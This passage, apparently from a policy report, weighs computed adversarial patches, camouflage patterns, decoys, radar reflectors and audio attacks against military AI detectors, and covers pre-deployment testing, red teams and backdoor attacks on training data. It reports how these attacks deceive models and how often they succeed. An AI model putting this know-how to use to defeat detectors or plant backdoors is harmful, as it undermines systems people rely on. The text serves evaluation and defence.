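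Du and colleagues' patches worked from 40 and 60 metres, while the Jeep's stopped working at about 30, so height doesn't explain the different results. Ground sample distance might, since the teams used different cameras and detectors. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time outdoors, so the reasons for the disagreement are partly guesswork. Du and colleagues also flew no size-matched control, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from simply covering the roof.

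The result is best read as showing what a well-prepared attacker can do at one known place. An air base that an enemy photographs from predictable angles comes closest to these conditions, provided the base's owner has somehow obtained the enemy's model. A moving truck doesn't fit, because its crew can't choose the background or the angle.

The evidence that patches lose much of their effect between digital and physical tests is also weaker than it looks. Shrestha and colleagues cite two earlier studies that point to the same loss, but one is by members of the RAND team, and the other, by Woo and Lee, takes its outdoor data from Du and colleagues, whose attack worked outdoors. However, Zhang and colleagues reproduced many published attacks and failed with others, and they suspected that some papers had shown only their best examples.

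### One detection every 3.3 seconds

A patch that defeats the detector in 99% of frames might still fail against video, according to Zhang and colleagues. They calculate that the system will still identify the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds (100 frames at 30 frames per second), which is enough for good software to track it.

According to a note, the calculation assumes that errors in different frames are unrelated. But successive frames are 1/30 of a second apart and almost identical, so a patch that works in one will very probably work in the next, as with the repeated misses of the tank under snow.

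Suppose that a drone makes 100 passes of 10 seconds each over a truck with such a patch, recording 30,000 frames. The detector finds the truck in 300 of them, so the patch's success rate per frame is 99%. At that same rate, the detector finds the truck at least once in about 95 of the passes if its errors are independent from frame to frame, but in only one pass if every frame within a pass gives the same result.

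Real footage lies between these extremes. If the view changes enough to give the detector a new chance every T seconds, the average wait for a detection is roughly:

wait = T / (1 − success rate)

This gives 3.3 seconds with a new chance in every frame, 100 seconds with one every second, and more than eight minutes with one every five seconds. None of these tests includes a published measurement of T for patches, but Shrestha and colleagues' results suggest that it is much longer than one frame. They calculate their margins of error by vehicle because repeated views of one vehicle are not independent, and in the scale-model test a single camera position accounted for most of the change in score.

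A lone detection may not be enough for a track either. A truck at 60 kilometres per hour covers 55 metres in 3.3 seconds. On an empty road, software could connect two detections that far apart. In traffic, or with a detector that produces scattered false alarms, it would be less reliable at matching detections of the same vehicle. Many tracking programs also ignore an object until the detector has found it in several frames.

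Zhang and colleagues' conclusion may still be right, but because a drone changes its height and viewing angle as it approaches, circles or climbs, and the patch depends on both. In the simulation, a few tens of metres of extra height cut the success rate from 69% to 4%. A drone that flies through those heights would have long stretches of footage in which the patch hardly works, and it could easily track the truck during them. Video helps the defender because the viewpoint changes over seconds or minutes, and a high frame rate adds little. In any case, none of the outdoor tests came close to a 99% success rate.

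### Covering the whole target

A pattern that covers an entire vehicle is visible from the side and fills more pixels than a roof patch. At a ground sample distance of 56 centimetres, the top of a truck 7 metres long and 2.5 metres wide fills about 56 pixels, compared with 13 for the 2-metre patch. But the pattern has to fit curved and angled surfaces and work from every side, and a crew can't peel it off. Du and colleagues noted in 2021 that earlier attempts to cover whole cars had used only simulators or toy cars.

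Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VFACamou*, apply the idea to people, with a pattern for a long-sleeved shirt and trousers. Their software draws the pattern on a three-dimensional model of a moving person, at several sizes and under lighting that it estimates from the background. The objective has two parts:

total = detection term + λ × naturalness term

The detection term is the largest overlap between the person's true position and any box that the detector confidently labels "person". It falls to zero if the detector misses the person or labels the person as something else. The naturalness term penalises colours far from a set of standard military ones, such as jungle green, desert yellow and urban grey. It also keeps the local contrast near a chosen level, as in ordinary camouflage. The weight λ sets the balance between the two terms.

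In digital tests, a pattern computed on the detector Faster R-CNN hid the person from that detector in 93% of cases. The same pattern succeeded in 96% of cases against the closely related Mask R-CNN, 66% against YOLOv8 and 40% against YOLOv3. A pattern computed on YOLOv8 succeeded in 67% of cases against YOLOv8 but only 14% against its successor, YOLOv9. An attacker without access to the target model therefore can't predict from one detector how well a pattern will work against another. When the pattern wasn't trained at several sizes, its success rate against Faster R-CNN fell from 93% to 59%.

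The team also had the pattern printed on clothes, filmed a wearer from a drone, and reported strong performance outdoors. But the team trained the pattern only for camera angles between 2 and 18 degrees above the horizontal. At 18 degrees, a drone 100 metres away is only about 32 metres higher than its target. The training did not cover views from directly overhead, which show mainly the head and shoulders.

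An army could print an adversarial pattern in military colours on a vehicle's net or tarpaulin and still have something that blends in, but the colours might make the attack less effective. Shrestha and colleagues did not test military colours, but when they halved the vividness of their patch's colours, its success rate against one segmentation model fell from 15% to 10%. Three other palettes, about as vivid as the original but with different hues, scored 4%, 11% and 14%. Muted colours may therefore weaken a pattern without making it useless, and the choice of hues could matter more than how muted they are, though the researchers computed each palette only once.

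Yan and colleagues compared their pattern with four other computed patterns in the digital tests. A comparison with ordinary camouflage in the same colours would be more useful to an army, because a pattern can lower a detector's score without any optimisation, as the Dutch tests of fractal suits showed.

### Can software find the patch itself?

A person can easily spot a bright patch on a green truck, and its busy texture may help software find it too. Some defences search each image for small areas with unusually strong changes between neighbouring pixels and smooth those areas before the detector runs. Others locate the patch, cut it out and fill the hole from its surroundings. If the patch covers only the roof, the detector may then be able to recognise the vehicle from its cab and bonnet.

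The attacker can respond by making the pattern smoother. Shrestha and colleagues suggest that their patch might escape a defence based on fine texture because they had already removed the detail that a camera can't resolve, but they tested no defences. Smoothing can also weaken a patch. Woo and Lee's lost almost half its effect when they raised the penalty on texture from 1 to 40. Another option is to disguise the patch as something else, and Shrestha and colleagues mention one that imitates rust.

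Accuracy in locating patches does not reliably predict whether the detector will work again afterwards, according to a comparison of defences by Zheng and colleagues (2025), cited by Woo and Lee. Software may outline the patch perfectly and still leave too little of the vehicle visible, or its repair may confuse the detector in a new way.

An army could instead treat the patch as evidence of a target and send the image to an analyst. The patch would then become a signature itself, as the zebra stripes might. This would also produce false positives, because advertising on a van, a patterned tarpaulin or a pile of coloured crates can have the same strong local texture. If few vehicles carried patches, most alerts would probably be false, as in the earlier example of rare targets.

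## Do cheap methods work as well as adversarial patches?

Some do, but the results differ widely between tests. In a simulated city, a plain grey square hid vehicles from one model between half and two-thirds as often as a printable adversarial patch of the same size. Static and a lower sampling rate degraded a voice-recognition model more than an adversarial attack did, although the test put the attack at a disadvantage. On toy cars filmed at close range, an adversarial patch succeeded 26 times as often as a random pattern. Nobody appears to have filmed an adversarial pattern and ordinary camouflage on the same full-size vehicle from a drone.

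### RAND's case for ordinary methods

Zhang and colleagues studied how an enemy might hide one valuable object from American cameras, radars and radio receivers that feed AI systems. They concluded that ordinary techniques are often cheaper, more practical and more effective than computed ones such as adversarial patches, because a patch depends heavily on knowledge of the model and on the camera's position.

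They also argue that an enemy has no reason to settle for computed noise, which deceives only the model, if it has a transmitter that can alter a radar's pulses and send them back. Such a transmitter can add false objects to a SAR image or conceal real ones, which deceives analysts as well as models. The same reasoning favours a net rather than a patch if people examine the images, but less strongly if they see only what the software flags.

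*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) states that such attacks pose no serious threat to overhead detectors, at least with the models and methods of the time. It acknowledges that some of its evaluations were qualitative, and it adds little independent support because members of the same team wrote it.

RAND's conclusion covers only hiding. The team left decoys for later work because of limited time and resources and the sponsor's preference, so the study can't show whether a plywood launcher is better value than a computed pattern. It also doesn't cover patterns computed to make a detector detect a vehicle on empty ground, which would in effect be decoys printed on sheets. According to a note in the report, one drawback of decoys is that the false positives they cause give the other side examples to train on.

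Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, take a similar view of the risk to companies. They ask how much accuracy a company should give up for a "robust" model, one that resists attacks. If an error costs the same whether or not an attacker caused it, the answer is:

acceptable loss of accuracy = ordinary model's accuracy × share of inputs that are attacks

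If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacked, the acceptable loss is 0.95 percentage points, so the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate. The formula assumes that every attack defeats the ordinary model and none defeats the robust one. It also leaves out training, which can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation for a robust model.

An army may face far more attacks than a business does, because an enemy can paint its whole fleet. Suppose that half the vehicles a model examines carry a computed pattern. The acceptable loss would be 47.5 points if the pattern always worked, but about 6 points if it worked 12.7% of the time, as a printable patch did in one simulation. Much of the dispute over whether these attacks matter in war therefore depends on how often they succeed, and RAND's critics can cite some high success rates.

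### The case for computed patterns

In RAND's own test on small pictures, an attacker without access to the model still cut accuracy from 73% to 18%, although RAND says that attacks need a great deal of knowledge. In a simulated city, Shrestha and colleagues tested a printable patch against DeepLabv3, a segmentation model that was not used to compute it. The patch succeeded 77% of the time, compared with 17% for an unoptimised design of the same size. Against the segmentation model used to compute it, the patch succeeded only 13% of the time. The DeepLabv3 result is an outlier, though, and Shrestha and colleagues note that the share of vehicles this model could find without a patch was also anomalous.

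Patterns that cover the whole vehicle should lose less of their effect with distance than a roof patch. In *Texture- and Shape-Based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection*, Yeghiazaryan, Namburu and colleagues (2024) tested such patterns on computer-generated cars. They computed each pattern against three detectors at once using simple rendering software, then tested it again in Blender, which renders more realistically. The aerial photographs behind the Blender cars have a ground sample distance of 12.5 centimetres, coarser than the images in which Shrestha and colleagues' 2-metre patch had almost stopped working.

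The percentages below are the share of previously detected vehicles that the detectors missed after the change, minus any that they newly found.

| Change to the car | Simple renderer | Blender |
|---|---|---|
| Computed pattern, no restrictions | 96% | 70% |
| Computed pattern in squares of about 15 cm | 95% | 64% |
| Computed squares in five background colours, windows left clear | 13% | 45% |
| Random squares in five background colours | 3% | 20% |
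| Computed change of shape, original paint | 90% | 79% |

The most important comparison for an army is between the two rows with background colours. Random squares in five local colours are close to ordinary camouflage, and a crew could paint either version with the same brushes and five tins of paint. Computing the arrangement of the squares raised the success rate in Blender from 20% to 45%, even though the random squares also covered the windows. The computation took about six hours on one graphics card.

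This seriously challenges RAND's argument about cost. An army already planning to paint its trucks pays little extra for a better arrangement of the colours. If the attack fails, the paint still suits the surroundings, whereas a failed roof patch leaves a green truck with a bright patch on top.

The tests did not fully reproduce battlefield conditions. The attackers had access to the detectors, which had been trained only on computer-generated images. On real photographs, these detectors scored 49% to 64% average precision, compared with 80% to 96% for detectors trained on real photographs. Before any attack, their average precision was also lower in Blender (79% to 98%) than in the simple renderer (above 99%), which may be why even random squares did more harm in Blender. The gap of 24 percentage points between computed and random squares is therefore a better estimate of what the computation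 added than the 45% alone.

The last row may support the case for cheap methods. The computed shapes pushed parts of the bodywork outward by up to 40% of the car's width. That would be impractical to build in metal, but branches or a net over a frame change a vehicle's outline by as much. Yeghiazaryan and colleagues did not test random changes of shape, so nobody knows whether the bulges have to be in computed places.

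### Separating the pattern from the covering

A patch covers part of a vehicle and adds a pattern, and either could cause a detector to miss the vehicle. In *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* (2022), larger patches reduced vehicle detection more, with a correlation of 0.83 between size and effect. This correlation can't separate the two explanations, because a larger patch both covers more of the vehicle and displays more of the pattern. Comparing the patch with a *size-matched control*, a plain or unoptimised object of the same size, can separate them. If the patch causes the detector to miss 30 vehicles in 100 and the control causes it to miss 20, the optimised pattern accounts for only 10.

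At close range, a patch's pattern almost certainly matters. For *Attacking Object Detector Using A Universal Targeted Label-Switch Patch* (2022), researchers put printed patches on the bonnets of two remote-controlled toy cars and filmed them driving towards the camera. A patch computed to make the detector give the car a different label succeeded 95.9% of the time, compared with 3.7% for a patch of random pixels of the same size and shape.

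*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) describes a similar result on a road. A phone inside a car moving at about 7 kilometres per hour filmed a pedestrian. The detector found the pedestrian with a confidence above 0.9 when they held a blank sheet of paper, but not when they had a computed patch on A4 paper on their chest. This was a simple test on one road, and the researchers say they could not fully control the lighting and positions.

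In both tests, the camera was close enough to record the pattern in detail. A drone's camera records less of the pattern, but the patch still covers the same share of the roof. A control should therefore produce more of the total effect when viewed from above, and it did in the simulated city.

### A grey square against a computed patch

Shrestha and colleagues placed objects 2 metres across on vehicles and counted how often SegFormer-B0, a segmentation model, missed a vehicle it had found without the object. A rate of 0.082 means the model missed the vehicle in 8.2% of the views where it had previously found it.

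| Object on the vehicle | Success rate | Vehicle pixels lost outside the object |
|---|---|---|
| Unoptimised cargo design | 0.001 | Not reported |
| Plain grey square | 0.082 | 0.5% |
| Printable patch | 0.127 | 1.9% |
| Patch with unrestricted pixels | 0.265 | 3.6% |

The unrestricted patch did about three times as well as the grey square, but the team computed it without simulating the printer, so its rate doesn't apply to a printed patch on a truck. The printable patch did about one and a half times as well as the square. Most of the vehicle pixels it removed were directly under it, as one would expect if it worked mainly by covering the vehicle.

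The paper uses the cargo design, rather than the grey square, as its size-matched control. The software made the printable patch by recolouring this design, so comparing the two shows the effect of the recolouring. Optimisation accounts for nearly all of the 0.127 by this comparison, but for only 0.045 of it when the grey square is the control.

The paper doesn't explain why two unoptimised objects of the same size performed so differently. One clue is that both made the model recognise more of a box truck's plain body as vehicle, and the cargo design had the stronger effect. The design may look like part of a truck to this model, while a grey square may look more like road. The grey square's result matters more to an army deciding whether to compute a patch, because its crews could easily use a grey tarpaulin instead.

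The gap is also uncertain. The team computed the printable patch three times from different random starting points, and 0.127 was the lowest rate, with an average of 0.147 and a high of 0.172. All these rates come from repeated views of only three vehicles, so other vehicles could give different results.

### Almost no net effect on detectors

The same printable patch had little effect on models that draw boxes around objects. The last column shows what the paper calls the net success rate, which is the success rate minus the rate for the unoptimised cargo design.

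| Detector | Printable patch | Cargo design | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 0.051 | 0.034 | +0.017 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.029 | 0.011 | +0.018 |
| FCOS | 0.053 | 0.049 | +0.004 |
| YOLOv8n | 0.041 | 0.037 | +0.005 |

In 1,000 views of vehicles that FCOS could otherwise find, the patch would hide 53 and the ordinary design 49. Reporting only the patch's figure would greatly overstate the benefit of computing it. Even a second patch, computed without regard to the printer's colours, had a net rate of at most 0.026 against any of the four detectors.

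The team used RetinaNet itself to compute the patch, so lack of access to the detector can't explain this. In most views, the detector's score fell slightly but stayed above the threshold of 0.5. In the successful examples the paper shows, scores fell from 0.57–0.90 to 0.42–0.49, so the patch mainly hid vehicles by pushing their scores just below the threshold.

The two kinds of model also fail in different ways. The paper counts a vehicle as found by a segmentation model only if the predicted and true areas overlap by at least 50%, and a patch can reduce that overlap just by removing the pixels beneath it. A detector can recognise the uncovered cab and bonnet and still draw a box around the whole vehicle. This probably explains much of the difference.

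### Static against a computed attack on speech

The RAND team's most direct comparison used voices rather than vehicles. In their scenario, one side intercepts the other's radio messages and uses software to identify the speaker. The team tested recordings of 100 Mandarin speakers, altering the sound in several ways that a human listener would still understand.

| Change to the recording | Speakers identified correctly |
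|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Computed attack | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

A recording's sampling rate is the number of sound measurements it contains per second. Reducing it by 10% considerably lowered the software's accuracy, although people could not hear the difference. Anyone can make this change without knowing anything about the model.

The comparison is weaker than the table suggests because Carlini and Wagner designed the computed attack for another purpose. It adds faint static that makes speech-to-text software output a sentence the attacker chose. The RAND team altered a recording of "we plan on retreating" so that software transcribed it as "continue forward". They found that the attack could succeed every time if given about a minute of computing for each second of sound. They then measured how well it hid the speaker's identity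 from a different model. The fall from 82% to 70% is a side effect, and an attack designed against speaker identification might have done much more damage.

The ordinary changes also had a practical advantage independent of this mismatch. When the team played the computed recording into a microphone and transmitted it by radio, background noise canceled the attack. In another trial, the radio link added so much static that transcription failed for both altered and unaltered recordings.

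But the computed attack was much harder to pick out in a statistical analysis of the recordings, where those with static, lower volume or a lower sampling rate formed clearly separate groups. An army could also counter the change in sampling rate by converting all recordings to the lowest rate and training one model on the converted recordings.

The RAND report also describes FAKEBOB, a 2021 attack on speaker recognition. The attacker only needs to be able to send recordings to a model and see its answers. The attack's success rate was 70–100% when played through the air and 34–68% when transferred to other models. Most tests of such attacks take place in quiet rooms with the loudspeaker beside the microphone, but Zhang and colleagues accept that audio attacks may be approaching practical use. They did not test FAKEBOB and static on the same recordings, which would have been a much fairer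 comparison.

### Radar reflectors

A corner reflector is made of three metal plates. Zhang and colleagues estimate that one only a foot (30 centimetres) wide can have a radar cross-section, a measure of echo strength, of 500 square metres. In a SAR image, the resulting bright spot can swamp the weaker pattern of points that a model uses to recognise a vehicle.

The team simulated this with radar pictures of ten military vehicle types pasted into larger scenes. Adding a reflector to the centre of each vehicle reduced the detector's mAP from 57% to 32%. Reflectors at random places in the scene left it at 57%. This suggests the detector did not mistake bare reflectors for vehicles, so they would have made poor decoys. The team also searched for the most damaging positions for three reflectors in a few images and found the reflectors worked best clustered near one vehicle.

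Retraining on images with reflectors brought mAP back to 56%. A small reflector evidently leaves enough of the vehicle's own echo for a model to learn from, so it acts more like stripes than like smoke. But this result covers only one size of reflector in one position. Zhang and colleagues expect that a large enough reflector, or several together, could hide everything nearby. Retraining wouldn't help then, because the image wouldn't contain the vehicle's echo.

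Reflectors also attract attention. Simple software can find very bright spots without machine learning, and an analyst who sees one in an empty field may send a drone with a camera. The experiment shows that a cheap method can work until the model is retrained, but it didn't include a computed radar attack, so it doesn't show that the cheap method works better. The successful computed attacks that the report mentions altered only image files.

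### The methods side by side

The table collects the evidence on hiding and decoys. Entries without a figure or a test are judgements based on how each method works.

| Method | Knowledge needed | Cost | Use on a moving vehicle | What a person sees | Effect on other sensors | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net or thermal cover | Which sensors the enemy uses | Low to moderate | Limited, especially against heat | A mound or a faint shape | Varies with the material | Lasts where it removes information |
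| Striped paint | None about the model | Low | Yes | A very conspicuous truck | Little on heat or radar | Probably fails |
| Decoy | What the enemy's sensors record | $26 to $100,000 in reported cases | Usually stationary | A target, if the copy is good | Only on sensors it imitates | Lasts if the copy is good enough |
| Small radar reflector | That the enemy uses radar | Low | Probably | A small metal object | None on cameras | Failed in simulation |
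| Computed roof patch | The model or a good substitute, and the likely view | Cheap to print, dear to prepare | Yes, but the view keeps changing | A bright pattern | Little on heat or radar | Probably fails |
| Computed full-body pattern | The model or a good substitute, and local colours | From $2,000 for a vinyl wrap, less for painted squares | Yes, if windows stay clear | Anything from garish colours to ordinary camouflage | Little on heat or radar | Untested |

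The cost column has the weakest evidence. Zhang and colleagues recommend that the Pentagon estimate what an attack would cost an enemy, but they publish no prices. Yeghiazaryan and colleagues give the price of a commercial car wrap and otherwise rate each method as good, neutral or bad. Neither study measures how much it costs to hide one vehicle.

A small gain can still be worth paying for. Suppose, using invented figures, that a truck costs $100,000 and a drone destroys it unless the model misses it. If the chance of a miss is 8.2% with a grey square and 12.7% with a patch, the patch is worth $4,500 more per truck, which is probably more than the printing costs. Over 1,000 trucks the gain is $4.5 million, but that also has to cover obtaining or imitating the enemy's model. If a net raised the chance of a miss to 50%, it would be worth nearly $42,000 more per truck than the grey square and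 would not require the enemy's model. The patch makes sense mainly on trucks that have to drive, because a net gets in the way.

### Comparisons missing outdoors

Several of the most useful comparisons don't seem to have been made outdoors. Nobody has published a test in which a drone films the same full-size vehicle with a computed pattern, a random pattern in the same colours and a plain covering of the same size. There is also no such test comparing a patch with a net, or Russian-style stripes with a computed pattern of equally strong contrast. The RAND team filmed their Jeep with and without patches, but the report doesn't describe any plain posters of the same size.

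The radar and speech results have similar gaps. Nobody appears to have placed reflectors on real vehicles, flown a radar over them and measured a trained detector's performance before and after retraining. Nor does anyone appear to have compared FAKEBOB with ordinary static over a military radio link. Even laboratory comparisons of decoys with computed patterns are hard to find, although an army with a fixed budget might well have to choose between the two.

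## What can testing before deployment show?

An army can make some of these missing comparisons itself before it fields a model. Its tests can measure how often the model errs in the conditions the testers sampled, but they provide much less evidence about other conditions and can't rule out a deception that nobody has tried. American rules for such tests have become much more detailed since 2023, but the Pentagon has since roughly halved the office that wrote them.

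### Stating the conditions and sampling them

Testers start by stating the conditions in which the model should work. For example, the statement might read "military trucks and tanks on farmland, April to October, daylight camera, 100 to 400 metres up". Without one, a recall of 90% is hard to use, because nobody can tell whether it applies to a flight in February. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI-enabled systems, tells testers to define the "operational space" and collect evidence across all of it. It also calls for a model card, a short document of the model's intended uses, limits and test results.

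The statement also needs to include the mission, because the same model could pass testing for one mission and fail for another. The National Academies committee points out that a targeting system may need high precision at the expense of recall, while surveillance may need high recall.

Sampling the stated conditions quickly becomes expensive. If terrain, season, altitude, sensor and target type have four settings each, they make 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, or cells. Testing 100 vehicles in each cell takes 102,400 vehicles. Even then, a measured recall of 90% in one cell has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points at 95% confidence:

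margin = 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) ≈ 0.06

With so many cells, some will look weak by chance. If true recall were 90% everywhere, about ten of the 1,024 cells would still score 82% or lower, and the testers would have to retest them to find out whether anything was wrong. Adding a sixth condition with four values, such as type of covering, would raise the number of cells to 4,096.

Testers can run fewer tests by covering every pair of settings, such as winter with forest, instead of all 1,024 full combinations. Sixteen well-chosen combinations include every pair at least once, but they contain only 160 of the 640 possible triples of settings. If the model fails only when winter, forest and high altitude occur together, the test has a one in four chance of including that triple. Covering every triple takes 64 combinations.

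The manual suggests this approach, called combinatorial testing, among other methods. However, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because small changes in the input can change a model's output. Two images from the same cell may therefore give different results.

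### Held-out regions and seasons

Testing on a region or season left out of training works only if the developers never see the test images. The Department of Defense manual therefore describes four sets of data. Developers train the model on the first, tune it on the second, and share the third with the testers. The testers keep the fourth to themselves, and it must contain no examples from the other three and include some out-of-distribution examples.

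The ban on shared examples is a weak safeguard for video because near-identical frames count as different examples. The requirement for out-of-distribution examples does more to make the test realistic.

Keeping the test set secret also stops developers from choosing a model that scored well only by luck. Suppose they try 20 equally good models on the same 100 vehicles, each with a true recall of 90%. If the models' chance errors are unrelated, the highest score will be about 5.2 points too high on average. Testing the chosen model on a fresh set would remove this false gain. The test images also need to be kept from the enemy. The National Academies committee warns that an adversary who sees them can use them to work out how to make the model fail.

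Testing on one held-out region shows how the model performs in only that region. A better method is to train the model on three regions, test it on the fourth, and repeat this until each has been the test region once. If recall in the four tests is 88%, 85%, 80% and 52% (invented figures), reporting only the 76% average would hide the most useful result, that recall fell to 52% in one unfamiliar region. These tests cannot measure how the model handles new deceptions, because old footage shows vehicles as the enemy covered them at the time.

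### Simulated weather and blur

Software can add bad weather to images that people have already labelled. Using the haze formula given earlier, testers can set the share of light that gets through to 80%, 60%, 40% and 20%, and record recall at each level. The added weather causes covariate shift, so the labels stay valid. Applying every combination of four haze levels and three blur levels to 1,000 images produces 12,000 test images at almost no cost.

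The committee compares this testing to stress-testing hardware to find its limits. If recall stays above 80% until haze blocks more than half the light, operators can be told not to rely on the model in thicker haze.

Simulated tests cover only the changes that the software draws. A snow filter may whiten the ground but leave the tyre tracks visible, and it won't put soldiers in winter coats or move vehicles under trees. Testers can check for such gaps by comparing the model's recall on simulated snow with its recall on a small amount of real winter footage. If recall falls by 10 points in the simulation and 30 in the real footage, the simulation is too easy. The manual allows synthetic test data, but test plans must identify which data are synthetic, and the Pentagon's rules for validating simulations apply.

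### Field trials with camouflage and decoys

A field trial tests everything between the target and the operator, including the lens, the aircraft's vibration and the radio link. It also tests the version of the model that the drone carries. Engineers often compress a model to fit a small computer, which can change its results, and the manual tells testers to consider this. Testers must also evaluate whether users notice and react when the system behaves unexpectedly.

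To measure the effect of a net or pattern, testers need to film an uncovered vehicle and one with a size-matched control in the same place. For decoys, they need to place real launchers and copies side by side and record what share of each the model reports. This would give a measured rate of decoy acceptance to replace the invented 60% in the earlier example.

The main weakness of field trials is their small size. To show with 95% confidence that recall is above 95% in a single cell, a model must detect 59 out of 59 vehicles, because a model with a recall of exactly 95% would find all 59 only about 5% of the time (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048). Each vehicle must be a separate encounter, since repeated frames of one truck add little information. Testing all 1,024 cells this way would take more than 60,000 encounters, so a trial can check only a few cells, and only in the weather that occurs that week.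 The camouflage nets and vehicles may also differ from the enemy's.

### Red teams

A red team plays the enemy, either by trying a fixed list of known deceptions or by adapting to the model. An adaptive team might paint ten trucks, learn which ones the drone reported, and repaint those. An enemy adapts in a similar way when it copies the appearance of vehicles that survived. But a red team has limited time and imagination, so its failure to beat a model doesn't prove that an enemy will fail.

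Red teams also need to consider an enemy who tampers with the training data. In a *backdoor attack*, the enemy plants examples that teach the model to make an error whenever a particular trigger appears, such as a symbol on a roof. Without the trigger, the model works normally and can pass every test described so far. The National Academies committee calls testing against all possible triggers intractable. It wants testers to simulate a backdoor attack and check that the software monitoring the model detects the failure.

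The Pentagon's main public effort in this area is SABER, a programme run by its research agency DARPA. It aims to build a model red team for autonomous ground and air systems that could enter service within one to three years (DARPA's *SABER*). According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the red team will get different amounts of information about the system under test so that DARPA can see how much access matters. That could help settle the dispute over how much an attacker needs to know. One bidder asked whether defeating a single sensor would be enough, since the drone has both colour and thermal cameras. DARPA answered that the team would have to consider several sensors, which is harder than the patch experiments described earlier.

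DARPA acknowledges that nobody has demonstrated these attacks in operational settings and that the risks to battlefield systems "remain largely unknown". SABER's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told DARPA that there is no well-developed way to assess fielded systems for such weaknesses. AFCEA's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes SABER's tools as still in development. These accounts contain no attack success rates, so they are evidence of a gap in testing but give little indication of how vulnerable the systems are.

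### What has changed since the 2023 study

*Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies study requested by the Air Force, found that the service tested AI largely with ad hoc methods and had no standard, repeatable process. The Pentagon's operational test office had not yet published formal guidance on AI, and nobody below the Air Force's most senior leaders had the authority to change testing across the whole service. But the committee found that most of the projects it reviewed followed sound commercial practice.

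It recommended continuous testing throughout a model's life, a senior official to oversee it, and a red team whose findings would feed into later tests. It also found that research on attacks used standard datasets that could not adequately simulate attacks in operations, and that defences built for known attacks did not work against new ones.

The committee found that attacks requiring unimpeded access to a model are unlikely to be practical against protected Air Force systems. However, its chapter on technical risks adds that an attack developed on a more accessible model may still work against a protected one. Camouflage requires no access at all, so good computer security removes only part of the problem.

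The missing guidance has since been issued, with the manual taking effect in December 2024 and the guidebook following in February 2025. The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, so it covers the detectors discussed here. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, has also been preparing a guidebook on testing autonomous systems.

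The Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) provides shared test tools. Before it, each programme built its own test software, according to *CDAO JATIC*, by the American software company Kitware. *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), from CDAO, the Pentagon office then in charge of AI, says that JATIC tests only models and began with image classification and object detection. The document also lists a lack of tools for operationally realistic conditions among the problems to solve. JATIC can therefore help testers run the same checks on many detectors, but it doesn't replace a field trial.

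Testing is also harder because separate organisations develop and test military systems. Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024) argue that this makes many of the test methods researchers propose inadequate for Pentagon programmes. For example, a white-box test needs the model's weights, which the contractor may hold. The manual addresses this by instructing test organisations to help write access to models and training data into contracts.

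But in May 2025, five months after the operational test office issued the manual, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office's staff roughly in half, according to War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*. The office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. The article is a commentary mainly about generative AI, so it doesn't show that tests of detectors have become worse. However, a smaller staff can test under fewer conditions, and the article says the Pentagon relies on benchmarks supplied by vendors.

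The article attributes Maven's best-known score, 60%, and the human analysts' 84% to the same evaluations in the 18th Airborne Corps, so the two figures are probably more comparable than they first appeared. Both date from 2024, and according to the article, no newer public data show whether the gap between Maven and the analysts has closed.

A presidential memorandum of June 2026 makes "assurance" one of four pillars of AI policy for national security. Edwards (2026) reports in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* that this means systems should be reliable, robust and controllable. War on the Rocks objects that the memorandum assigns no office or money to this work, although it does order the creation of standard test methods.

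In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, which may explain part of that uncertainty. Ten projects are too few to support conclusions about the rest, and the survey did not measure any model's accuracy.

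### What a passing score supports

A passing score supports a claim about the conditions in the test. Extending it to the field requires knowing how much of the field the test covered. If c is the share of real encounters that resemble the tested conditions, and r is recall in those conditions, then recall in the field lies between two limits:

lowest = c × r

highest = c × r + (1 − c)

If a model has a tested recall of 90% and the tests cover 80% of the encounters it will face, its recall in the field is between 72% and 92%. The lower limit assumes that the model misses everything in untested conditions, and the upper limit assumes that it finds everything. If the enemy adopts a new covering and the tests then cover only 40% of encounters, the range widens to between 36% and 96%, so the test result, though still correct, gives very little information about how the model will perform.

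More tests against old deceptions narrow this range only if the enemy keeps using those deceptions. A model that detects trucks under all twelve camouflage nets captured last year may still miss trucks under a new type of net.

Supporters of adaptive red teams can reply that an army needs to know how much time and money an enemy would have to spend to find a net that works, and doesn't need to predict the thirteenth net. Suppose a red team spends 12 days and 40 flights before it finds a $600 covering that cuts recall from 90% to 40%. The army then knows that defeating the model costs no more than $600 per truck in materials. If engineers retrain the model and the red team then needs another 30 days and a $2,000 covering, the retraining has probably made the model harder to beat.

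This is a good reply, and it makes a measure of the red team's effort more useful than a pass or fail. A success proves that an easy way to defeat the model exists, but 30 days without success shows only that one team didn't find one. The enemy may be more skilled or luckier, or it may get thousands of attempts in combat where the red team had 40 flights. It may also know less about the model and need longer. Several independent teams with different levels of access would give a better estimate than one team of how much effort an enemy needs.

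### When the rules call for another test

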